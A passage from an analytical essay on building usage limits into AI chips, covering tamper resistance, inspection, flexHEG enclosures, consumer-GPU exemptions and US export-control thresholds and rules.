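The CD-R standard avoided this problem by restricting only machines that could record nothing but music and exempting home computers. Nearly every AI chip, like a home computer, can be used for many purposes.

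A chip or data centre can get some of the missing information from patterns in the computing work. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The tests were in cloud systems where nobody was trying to hide anything, and the classifiers only distinguished AI training from other computing, not permitted training from forbidden training.

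The amount of computation is another clue, and the one current law uses. Large training runs are more likely to produce the most capable models, so a limit on size catches some of what regulators worry about. But Ansari notes that developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, and that models well below the legal thresholds can already pose serious risks. Lowering the limit to catch those models would also catch many harmless projects at universities and companies. A regulator would at least want to be able to change the limit, which rules out a mark that lasts for the life of the chip.

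Information about the user can fill gaps in the chip's own measurements. Cloud companies already restrict access to AI models by organisation, project or individual access key, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). They can ask customers who they are and withdraw access if the answer turns out to be false. An operating licence could bring some of this judgement to a chip in a private data centre, because the regulator could ask about the owner and the planned work before signing the licence. The chip would only have to check the signature.

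Petrie suggests that later versions of the embedded off-switch could use licences that permit work only on particular models. A regulator could then approve a medical model and refuse an unknown one, although both would use the same arithmetic. The regulator would have to examine a great many models or allow most of them by default, and approving a model would not control how people used its results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a computer system for security flaws. The person running it may intend to repair the flaws or to exploit them, but the computation would be the same, so the guarantee processor could not distinguish the two cases.

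## Can a usage limit resist tampering by the person who owns the device?

A rule is of little use if the chip's owner can switch it off, even if the chip can apply it correctly. The owner keeps the chip in a building they control, can take as long as they like and, under the stricter proposals, may have a strong reason to try. None of the published designs for AI chips is guaranteed to stop every attacker. Designers mostly hope to make tampering more expensive than it is worth, or to ensure that it leaves traces for an inspector or ruins the chip.

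### Resistant, evident and responding

O'Gara and colleagues define the main terms in a report that grew out of a 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. Altering a tamper-resistant device takes more resources than some attackers have, but others can still do it. The chip on a bank card, for example, holds a secret key that a pickpocket has no practical way to copy, but a well-equipped laboratory might be able to.

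A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, though it does not prevent the attack. Electricity companies put numbered seals on household meters for this reason. A resident can break the seal but can't easily hide the damage from the next meter reader.

A tamper-responding device detects an attack and acts on it. For example, IBM sells security modules that protect secret keys for other computers and erase the keys when they detect an intrusion.

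O'Gara and colleagues reserve the word "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat. By that definition, the same device could be tamper-proof against a smuggler but only tamper-resistant against a government.

### Altering the mark, disabling the check or moving the work

A usage limit can fail even if nobody touches the mark. Three questions cover the main possibilities:

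- Can anyone alter the mark?
- Can anyone make the reader ignore it?
- Can anyone move the work to a device that never checks?

The mark on a CD-R is hard to alter once the factory has moulded it into the groove. But the bit has no signature, so a manufacturer could set it to 1 on discs for which it never paid a royalty, and home recorders would accept them.

The recorder gave less protection than the disc. The scheme relied on manufacturers to build recorders that obeyed U1, but they had little reason to stop their own customers from getting around it. A manufacturer that didn't also sell blank discs earned the same whichever kind of disc its customers bought, and the royalty on the discs went to the music industry.

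But few owners had much reason to tamper with either. Suppose a music blank cost a dollar more than a data blank and someone recorded 50 discs a year. Modifying a home recorder would have saved that person $50 a year, but so would using the burner in the family computer, which needed no modification. Because switching was so easy, the disc flag probably never faced a serious test of its resistance to tampering, so its long life is weak evidence that it was hard to defeat.

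AI chips differ on all three points. A signed licence is harder to falsify than U1 because a forger would need the authority's private key or a flaw in the signature method. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key, giving different batches of chips different keys, and using more than one signature method. A single theft or mathematical discovery would then be less likely to unlock every chip.

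Protecting the reader, the part of the chip that checks the licence, is harder because an owner who disables the check does not need to forge a licence. The first version of Nvidia's mining limit lasted less than a month, even though it only had to deter people who wanted to earn a few dollars a day from a gaming card.

Whether an owner can move the work to other chips depends on how many capable chips the rule doesn't cover, including those already in data centres. Stronger protection on the new chips would not change that number, and it could make the older chips more valuable.

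### Why possession helps an attacker

Someone who attacks a bank's server over the internet can only send it messages. The bank can watch for suspicious ones, repair flaws, and disconnect the machine. People who attack their own chip face none of these obstacles. They can take it off the network, study it for months without anyone noticing, and buy another if they break it.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security engineers have worked mainly to protect users' secrets from outsiders, whereas under a usage limit the user may be the attacker. Using an existing security feature to enforce a limit also gives people more reason to attack it and makes a failure more serious. Its record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of how well it would enforce a limit.

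Nvidia's H100 chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can prove to another computer which software it has loaded. According to a 2024 RAND Corporation report quoted by Ansari, Nvidia designed these features for cloud services, where many customers share the same machines, and they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim its confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the operator of the machine, can withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

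Protected areas inside ordinary processors have a mixed record even against attackers who never open the case. Researchers repeatedly found serious flaws in Intel's version, SGX, and Ansari considers that history a warning.

Owners could instead prove mathematically that they had followed the rules, without special hardware. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, think such proofs are worth pursuing but require far too much computation to use for AI at present. They argue that software checks without protected hardware leave attackers many easy ways to interfere.

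It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain an advantage over time. The instruments for examining and altering chips are becoming cheaper and more capable, partly because chip makers need them to find manufacturing faults. But chips are also becoming denser and more complicated, which makes it harder for attackers to find the part they want. O'Gara and colleagues add that this complexity also makes it harder for an inspector to find something an attacker has hidden.

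### Three tiers of adversary

Ansari argues that asking whether a chip is tamper-proof is the wrong way to judge it, because the answer depends on the opponent. Ansari divides likely opponents into three tiers:

| Adversary | What they could realistically do | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial: a company avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Mostly exploit weak software or gaps in the checks | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
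| Non-state: a well-funded group in a country that tolerates it | Physically attack selected chips | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| State: a government with specialised chip laboratories | Alter individual chips, or interfere with a whole production run | Leave evidence that others can detect |

Existing methods such as signed firmware could in principle protect against commercial attackers. Non-state groups could realistically attack chips physically, but Ansari does not expect them to do so on an industrial scale. A state could probably defeat the protection on any one chip, but altering thousands individually would be uneconomic, so Ansari considers interference during design or manufacturing the greater danger.

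The cost of unlocking the thousandth chip matters more than the cost of unlocking the first, because one unrestricted chip cannot train a leading model in a useful time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips.

The main opponent Petrie considers fits between Ansari's second and third tiers. It is a secret project outside government, with a budget of about $1 billion, that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If it had to attack them one at a time, it could spend up to $100,000 on each. If one method worked on every chip, it would pay to develop that method only once, and the cost per chip would fall as it unlocked more.

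Petrie proposes that auditors take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design to detect interference at the factory. Petrie and Aarne would publish the design of the guarantee processor so that people outside the company could make this comparison. They also suggest using three such processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result when their results differ.

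How dangerous an attacker is depends partly on its resources and partly on how much it minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use an older classification based on the second factor. Attackers at one end spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. Covert attackers spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and open attackers do not care who finds out. A government could change from covert to open in a day by withdrawing from a treaty, without acquiring any new equipment.

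### The case for evidence and inspection

For international agreements, Ansari recommends tamper evidence backed by inspection, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency accounts for declared nuclear material, visits sites and uses remote surveillance. It works with the consent of governments and cannot switch off their reactors remotely, so it relies on the risk of discovery to deter cheating.

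The same approach could work for AI chips because inspectors would not need to examine all of them. If a fraction *f* of the chips show signs of tampering and inspectors choose *n* at random from a large stock, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the owner of a data centre with 10,000 chips had altered 500 of them (5%), inspectors who examined 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

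A smaller programme would be harder to catch. If a country had declared a million chips and altered 2,048 of them, enough to repeat DeepSeek's training run, inspectors would have to examine about 1,460 chips for the same chance of catching it. If their test missed half the altered chips, they would need to examine roughly twice as many, which is still less than 0.3% of the stock.

These figures assume that the owner declares every chip and cannot predict which ones the inspectors will choose. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable register of chips. Ansari rates registers as near-term and physical inspection as deployable now. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, since data centres usually have cameras already. They say some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but think breaking the seals on a large share of a data centre's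 chips unnoticed would be hard.

Inspection takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also cites work by Miles Brundage and colleagues on the most demanding level of AI auditing, which would include short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample hardware. They concluded that this level was not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

A training run as long as DeepSeek's, about eight weeks, could also begin and end between two annual inspections. The inspectors might later prove that someone had broken the agreement, but the model would already exist. This approach can deter an owner only if the penalty matters more to them than the model does.

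Petrie and Aarne think modest hardware protection may be enough for domestic regulators, because a company would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat the checks. A regulator can also fine the company, which an international inspector may have no power to do.

### An enclosure that disables the chip

Some owners would refuse inspections, and some harms might happen too quickly for inspections to help. For these cases, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) makes an enclosure that responds to tampering a core part of its flexHEG proposal. The enclosure is meant to resist tampering even by governments.

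Fine conductors would run through the enclosure's walls, and sensors would measure their electrical properties. A breach would change the readings and trigger a response, which could disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. A battery would keep the sensors working when the chip had no other power, and losing the battery would also trigger the response.

Another version would not need a battery while the chip was off. Small manufacturing differences give each enclosure its own electrical characteristics, and the processor inside could calculate a secret key from them each time it started. Damage to the enclosure wall would change these characteristics, so the processor would get the wrong key and could not decrypt data it needed. The calculation may take seconds, which Petrie and Aarne consider too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

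Manufacturers have used these enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic processors, the small chips that handle secret keys. FIPS 140, the US government standard for such equipment, has four levels. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at the highest level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public report of anyone breaking any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device.

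That record is encouraging but hard to interpret. The manufacturers publish little about their defences, which limits what independent researchers can assess. A government that had found a way past them would also have good reason to keep it secret.

AI chips are harder to enclose than cryptographic processors because they need many fast connections and produce far more heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a 700-watt chip losing its heat through two centimetres of copper would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the copper, so it would reach 62°C if the outside were at 20°C. The chip could work at that temperature, but the enclosure wall would have to contain sensors and still conduct heat almost as well as solid copper. The enclosure could instead contain its own liquid cooling, which would pass heat to a second liquid at the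 boundary.

Designers also have to decide how much hardware to put inside each enclosure. An enclosure around a whole rack of servers would be quicker to design than one fitted to each chip, but a single breach would expose every chip in the rack, and technicians could not open the enclosure to replace a broken part. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the rack could keep working after a few failures.

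False alarms would be expensive because the response is permanent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, one false alarm per thousand chips each year would destroy 100 working chips. Less sensitive sensors would reduce that loss but might miss some real attacks.

The strongest economic argument for this design is that failed attempts use up chips. If a chip costs $30,000 and one attempt in four succeeds, an attacker would spend an average of $120,000 on chips for each one unlocked, plus the cost of staff and equipment. The cost per unlocked chip would fall if attackers learned from their failures and succeeded more often.

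In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it was unclear whether a government could defeat the best existing enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that governments probably could, although the cost per device was difficult to estimate. Nobody has published that cost, and the design's value against a determined state depends on it. Petrie and Aarne still considered the best enclosures very difficult to defeat, so the design remains promising against smugglers and companies.

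### Thousands of separate checks

Petrie's off-switch relies on thousands of security blocks instead of a single barrier. An attacker normally has to find only one weakness, while the defender has to protect everything. Petrie argues that the number of blocks reverses this, because an attacker would have to get past most or all of them without damaging the adjacent circuits.

Suppose an attacker had to defeat all 10,000 blocks on a chip and had a 99.9% chance of defeating each one. If the attempts were independent, the chance of unlocking the whole chip would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

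But the attempts might not be independent, because if every block had the same design flaw, one discovery could help an attacker defeat all of them. Petrie would therefore put several independently designed kinds of block on each chip, including some that did not use public-key signatures and some that used no cryptography. In the main design, the blocks store only a public key, so an attacker who read one would learn nothing secret.

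This variety would take more engineering, because designers would have to test every kind of block and each additional kind could have its own faults.

Ansari sees opposite weaknesses in Petrie's two approaches. The blocks offer redundancy, but they are exposed across the chip with no single barrier around them. A guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect because designers can concentrate on one boundary, but all the protection depends on that boundary. A manufacturer could combine the two, and Petrie lists enclosures among the additional defences for the blocks.

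Regular chip replacement would help both designs. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years or that a new generation arrives every two. A manufacturer could fix known flaws in each generation, which would force attackers to start again. Home recorders had no such cycle, because U1 had to mean the same thing on every machine for as long as people used the machines.

### Doubts about the hardware, and what engineers have tested

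RAND's report describes several possible hardware-enabled mechanisms but concludes that they need more research before anyone can rely on them when an adversary has the hardware. Ansari quotes that conclusion and rates protection this strong as still needing research and development in 2026.

Lennart Heim, who has written extensively about regulating AI through computing power, has similar doubts. Ansari quotes Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues calling remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". Ansari also cites other work in which Heim and colleagues found it highly feasible for cloud companies to monitor basic facts, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. But they thought nobody could yet verify the details of the customer's work without looking at the code or data, although protected hardware was bringing this closer.

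Even a perfect enclosure would not resolve Heim's second doubt, because protecting a chip does not enable it to detect what a computation is for. Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield have also warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties, which makes it harder to solve the problem by having the hardware monitor its owner more closely.

The available tests cover parts of these systems, often on different equipment:

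| Protection | What exists | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and proof of loaded software | Features on sale in Nvidia's H100 | Resistance to an owner with physical access |
| Seals and cameras | Equipment used to monitor nuclear materials | Reliable detection across large numbers of AI chips |
| Enclosure that responds to tampering | Certified products for cryptographic processors | A version that can cool and connect an AI chip |
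| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures power use | Secure enforcement of rules on a working AI chip |
| Security blocks | A published design | A working chip that contains them |

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described the flexHEG prototype as a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. They intended the prototype as a starting point for other researchers and said it would not meet all their security requirements.

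O'Gara and colleagues found that engineers had not extensively tested existing tamper protections on high-performance AI chips. Much of the earlier research concerned smartcards and small controllers, which use far less power. Testing on real AI chips may be difficult without help from the companies that design them. Researchers could begin with reprogrammable chips, but these would not reproduce every problem of heat, speed and packaging.

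Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG systems to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That date now looks unachievable for hardware built into new chips, since by their estimate just adding it to the leading designs could take one to four years.

Larger enclosures could be ready sooner because they would need fewer changes to the chips. Petrie and Aarne note that the enclosure could even be an entire data centre. Guards and cameras would then take over much of the tamper detection from the sensors, but the authority would have to trust whoever controlled the building.

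## Would an exemption for some chips or users reopen the gap?

Owners of home stereo recorders had little need to tamper with them, because the exempt burner in a computer did the same job. An exemption for some AI chips, or for some of their users, could undo a limit in the same way if three conditions hold:

- exempt devices can do the job that the limit restricts;
- the people the limit targets can get exempt devices cheaply;
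- nobody answers for how people use them.

The argument that an exemption reopens the gap depends on exempt devices being cheap, able to do the restricted work, and owned by people who don't expect an inspection. A cheap device is harmless if it can't do that work, and a capable one may be too expensive for most of the people the limit targets. Even if exempt devices are cheap and capable, their owners may still follow the rule if they expect an inspector to ask how they have used them.

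Suppose people do 100 units of an activity each year and could easily move 60 of them to exempt devices. The limit would then reach at most 40 units, however well engineers protect it, and fewer if some of those 40 continue on modified devices. This calculation only works if the units measure the activity that the limit targets. If 60 of every 100 units of computing took place on exempt gaming cards, but all 60 were games, the exemption would not weaken a limit on AI training.

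### CD recorders met all three conditions

A computer's CD burner could make the same music CDs as a home recorder. Many families already had a burner for other reasons, so to switch they only had to buy blank data discs. Nobody was held responsible for the copies, because the CD-R standard placed no duty on the burner's owner and the Audio Home Recording Act did not cover computers.

Studio recorders were also exempt. Few families would have bought one to save money on blank discs, but a pirate selling thousands of copies could have justified the cost. If only studio recorders had been exempt, the limit would still have covered most home copying but missed commercial pirates.

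### AI proposals exempt the opposite group

The CD scheme restricted mass-market machines and exempted professional ones. Most AI proposals would do the reverse, restricting data-centre chips and exempting consumer ones. The approaches differ because home copying was spread across millions of households, while training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips with fast links between them, and few organisations have that many. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that anyone will ever be able to train a very powerful model across many home computers.

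Copying the professional exemption literally to AI chips would exempt the users who matter most. A company training the next leading model would not need permission to use its chips, while a teenager with a gaming card would. Tightening the definition of "professional" would not help, because working in a studio was a rough sign that someone was not a home copier of CDs, whereas professional skill and equipment in AI are signs that someone can do what the limit is meant to control.

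One version of flexHEG would exempt most professionals. Under what Aarne and Petrie call targeted deployment, only chips that go to distrusted buyers or countries would have a guarantee processor, the second chip that monitors the AI chip. This suits export controls, which aim to keep chips away from particular buyers. It could not support a worldwide limit on training, because the exempt owners would include the companies that train the largest models. A distrusted buyer might also obtain unrestricted chips illegally. Aarne and Petrie suggest that keeping those chips in well-regulated data centres would reduce this risk.

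### Whether gaming cards could replace data-centre chips

If a limit applied to all new data-centre chips, the main exempt devices would be consumer graphics processors. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt them if there were reasonable efforts to make them less useful for large-scale computing and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined the same possibility for China under US export controls and was more worried.

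Neither source's argument relies on gaming cards being too weak for AI work. Aarne and Petrie accept that the best ones are not dramatically less powerful than data-centre chips and are arguably better value. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. Gaming cards also fit awkwardly in server racks, and their driver software causes difficulties in large systems. IAPS thought a substantial engineering effort could overcome these problems, and cited reports of Chinese workshops rebuilding gaming cards for AI work.

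Price is not much of an obstacle either. According to IAPS, a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip. A developer using cards that run at a third of the speed would need about 6,100 of them to match the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3, but they would cost less than a third as much. Electricity, building space and engineers' time would use up some of that saving.

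Getting enough cards is harder. IAPS estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands of consumer GPUs, or millions, over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the total to about a third. Such a stockpile would probably provide no more than about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. IAPS expected it to be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as it expected GPT-5 to use. OpenAI has since released GPT-5, so a developer who reached that target now would be catching up with an old model. IAPS concluded more broadly that consumer cards could support significant AI work but not let developers keep pace with the leaders.

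Aarne and Petrie doubt that enough consumer cards exist for stockpiling to matter. They also point out that, for legal and practical reasons, major companies do not use these cards for large AI projects, even though they are better value. This is most reassuring about companies that can choose between consumer and data-centre chips. The Chinese orders for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card, suggest that large companies with fewer choices will buy outside the data-centre range.

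The two sources differ most on who would have to account for the cards. Aarne and Petrie have in mind an international agreement under which inspectors would visit data centres and intelligence agencies would look for secret ones. Officials could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers. The larger the share of cards one buyer took, the more obvious the stockpile would be. An export control gives the United States no comparable right to inspect a data centre in China. The same exemption is therefore likely to be abused more under one country's export controls than under a treaty that opens data centres to inspection.

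Aarne and Petrie accept that, even under a treaty, people could use a few gaming cards to run an existing model or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular task). They expect flexHEG chips to help keep criminals from getting the weights of powerful models, which are the numbers that training produces. But this doesn't help when developers publish the weights, as DeepSeek does.

If small amounts of computing turned out to be a serious threat, Aarne and Petrie doubt that restricting new consumer chips would help much, because recalling the cards already sold would be impractical. Police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with the misuse instead. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a small tax on consumer chips that can run any software or have very fast network connections. The tax might lead to more consumer chips like those in games consoles, which make it difficult to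 run arbitrary programs.

### Chips already in use

A chip made before a limit takes effect is exempt in practice because it lacks the hardware for the check. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of existing data-centre chips, using manufacturers' records and any government registers. They hope owners could then return some for retrofitting with flexHEG hardware. The rest would stay on a register, and inspectors would visit at random to check that the registered owner still had them and had not added them to a large unregistered cluster.

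The census looks practical because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a fairly small number of multinational companies own the vast majority of these chips, keep them in a limited number of large data centres, and already have to keep records under export law. Nobody could have made a similar list of the CD burners in people's homes.

Because a register is cheap to run, Aarne and Petrie would set a low performance threshold for it, to include chips that do not yet seem dangerous. If officials later decided those chips were dangerous, they would know where to find them. An international body could also tighten the limits on clusters of unrestricted chips if models trained on them became more dangerous than expected.

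The census could not prove that a government had no secret data centre, and a government might press companies to falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie think it could still reduce the missing computing power to an amount comparable with other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. The existing stock would then still leave a gap in the limit, but one similar in size to the gap the consumer exemption already allows.

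### How US export rules separate the two kinds of chip

US export law already distinguishes data-centre chips from consumer chips by performance and intended market. The main category is 3A090. The October 2023 rule, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the category's earlier tests with simpler ones. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives a later text in full.

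The category is based on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits in each number)

A chip that can perform 150 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is the main threshold. A second measure, performance density, divides the score by the area of the chip. It catches smaller chips that pack a lot of performance into little space. For exports to China, the combination works like this:

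| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Needs a licence | Exporter may use a notification procedure |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Needs a licence | Outside the category |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 to 2,400 with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter may use a notification procedure | Outside the category |

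A gaming card that scores 4,700 is outside the category, but a data-centre chip with the same score and a density of 6 needs a licence.

The October 2023 rule created the notification procedure, a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, an exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping a chip to China and include a data sheet or other evidence of how the maker designs and markets it. BIS then either confirms that the exporter may use the exception or requires a licence. The exporter also needs a written purchase order, and cannot use the exception if other rules about the buyer or its plans require a licence.

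For high-end consumer cards, the October 2023 rule requires notice and leaves BIS to decide whether to require a licence. This is less strict than some reports suggested. AleksandarK's *China Circumvents US Restrictions, Still Acquiring NVIDIA GPUs*, for example, listed the GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card among the products the United States had prohibited Nvidia from exporting to China.

The consumer provisions appear to remain in force. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740* still listed the notification exception in August 2026. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed a worldwide licence requirement that the government had never enforced. It added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of chips being diverted to others. The rule's summary mentions no change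 to the performance thresholds or to the treatment of chips not meant for data centres.

### Renting a chip instead of buying one

The November 2026 rule mainly concerns a different gap, remote rental. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one. A data centre in another country could buy the chip lawfully, never move it, and sell its computing power over the internet. A location check would not detect this, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be.

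Cloud access can therefore meet all three conditions even if every chip is a restricted model in a known building. The rented chips can do the job, the customer pays only for the hours it needs, and the data centre's operator may never ask what the chips are being used for. The nearest equivalent for CDs would be a shop that copied albums on its computer's burner for anyone who walked in.

The new rule makes more people responsible for how chips are used. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts this amount at a combined TPP of 12 million, which equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold or about 570 chips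 with a TPP of 21,000 each. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.

According to Morrison Foerster, a law firm, the rule also applies if the chips' use changes after they are sold. A data centre that starts with only European customers and later provides more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point, even if it was not the original buyer of the chips. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence.

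The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people are shown. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But they run on the same chips as other AI models and use much the same arithmetic, so someone has to check that customers who rent chips for recommendations don't train something else on them. The rule assigns much of that work to data centres and exporters, which must investigate their customers and those customers' owners.

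### Four ways to draw the line

The CD-R standard and the consumer part of the export rules both classify products by their design and marketing. The seller knows a product's category before the sale, and the buyer doesn't have to do anything. The weakness is that the manufacturer supplies much of the evidence. US rules partly compensate by making chip factories presume that an advanced chip is for data centres unless they have specific evidence against it, such as a data sheet from an approved designer. IAPS recommended keeping the distinction for now because it knew of no technical definition that designers could not exploit. It also urged manufacturers to make consumer GPUs more clearly different from data-centre ones.

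An exemption based on a performance score doesn't depend on how a chip is advertised, but designers can aim just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with its export chips. The threshold also needs regular revision. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to review licence applications case by case for some chips bound for China with scores of up to 21,000, more than four times the main threshold. A single score can also miss powerful chips and catch ordinary ones. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* argues that China can still buy powerful AI accelerators that the thresholds miss. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes designers adding AI circuits to the central processors that run ordinary computers, which brings these processors within reach of the controls too.

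An exemption can depend on who the buyer is, so the same chip can be legal for one company and forbidden for another. In the five countries that the November 2026 rule added, companies with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter meets reporting duties. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* reproduces a list of buyers in the United Arab Emirates that could receive certain advanced chips without a licence as of August 2026. This approach depends on knowing who owns the buyer. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that BIS confirmed in May that the rules covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, while officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

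An exemption **by licensed use** would cover particular work that an authority approves, such as rendering films or running a medical model. This type of exemption fits the purpose of most limits most closely, but it requires the most judgement. Aarne and Petrie suggest a flexHEG chip could block a broad category of work, such as large training runs, unless its user had specific authorisation. The chip would then need to recognise only the size and type of the work, and a person could assess its purpose.

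These lines would affect four hypothetical users in different ways:

| | Design and marketing | Performance | Identity | Licensed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **University laboratory** that studies medical scans | Free with gaming cards, restricted with data-centre chips | Free with slow chips, restricted with a few fast ones | Approved, if it controls who logs in | Approved for scans, but a new project may need a new licence |
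| **Film-effects studio** with hundreds of GPUs | Depends on which product it bought | Probably restricted, though it trains no AI models | Approved | Approved for rendering |
| **Cloud company** that rents to strangers | Restricted with data-centre chips, free if it uses gaming cards | Restricted, unless every chip is slow | Approved, but its customers may not be | Approved only if it checks customers and large jobs |
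| **Reseller** that never uses the chips | Free to sell gaming cards to anyone | Free to sell slow chips to anyone | Approved, but the next buyer may not be | Nothing to approve until the final owner applies |

Universities already do some of the work that an identity rule requires. The export office at Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, tells staff to screen the parties they work with against lists of restricted organisations and people, and to contact the office if an activity involves China. This takes time, but a laboratory with a few dozen partners can manage it. A cloud company with thousands of customers would need to automate the screening, and would probably have to limit closer checks to customers who rent a lot of chips.

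Judging users by their hardware can misclassify them. A film studio may own as much computing power as a small AI company and have no interest in training a model. A licence for rendering would suit the studio, but only while it used its chips for nothing else. If it rented them out at night, it would become a cloud company and need the same checks on its customers as any other cloud company.

Resellers are the hardest case for an identity rule, because the approved buyer isn't the eventual user. Requiring them to report each sale would help, but a false name on the next invoice could still hide who has the chips. An operating licence in the chip handles this better, because the reseller could store and sell inactive chips that would start working only after an authority approved the final owner.

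No single dividing line works for all four users, so a workable limit would probably combine several. It could exempt ordinary gaming cards, which are too numerous to license one by one, based on their design and performance. It could require a licence for data-centre chips based on the owner and the use, with extra duties for cloud companies. It would still need a way to detect when somebody had gathered thousands of exempt cards in one building.

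### An exemption and a revocable licence

An AI chip that is exempt from the rule may run as fast today as one that has passed the check. An authority could later refuse to renew the second chip's licence, but it could not withdraw an exemption built into the first chip's hardware. With CDs, nobody could later withdraw either the exemption that a data blank relied on in a computer's burner or the permission that a music blank got by passing the check in a stereo recorder.

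Suppose the film studio goes bankrupt and sells its chips to a stranger. If the studio was exempt because its chips had no checking hardware, they will work for the new owner indefinitely. If the studio had week-long operating licences, the chips will stop within about a week unless the authority approves the buyer. While in business, the studio would have noticed little difference between the two arrangements.

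Legal approval alone does not give an authority this power. ST&R's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a US programme that vets data centres for physical security and cybersecurity, so that exporters can ship to approved ones without a licence for each order. If BIS withdrew a data centre's approval, it could stop the next shipment, but the chips already installed there would keep running. A gaming card that BIS had cleared under the notification procedure would also keep running if BIS withdrew its clearance.

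If the aim is to be able to withdraw permission later, trusted professionals should therefore get a licence rather than a chip without a check. This would let a hospital or film studio work normally without creating a supply of permanently unrestricted chips. But the hospital would depend on an authority to keep renewing its licence, and a mistake or political dispute could stop work that nobody meant to restrict.

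## Should governments require usage limits in AI chips?

If a licensing mistake stopped a hospital's chips, the hospital would be paying for a measure aimed at smugglers and reckless developers. A government that required usage limits would ask every buyer of AI chips to take that risk. The case for such a mandate rests on four premises:

1. The harm passes through chips that manufacturers can mark.
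2. The limit would hold against the people it targets.
3. Buyers and other governments can trust whoever holds the keys.
4. The benefit is greater than that of cheaper measures.

Opponents need to defeat only one of these. So far, though, the US Congress has mostly debated a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which concerns where exported chips are rather than what they compute.

### Where US law stands

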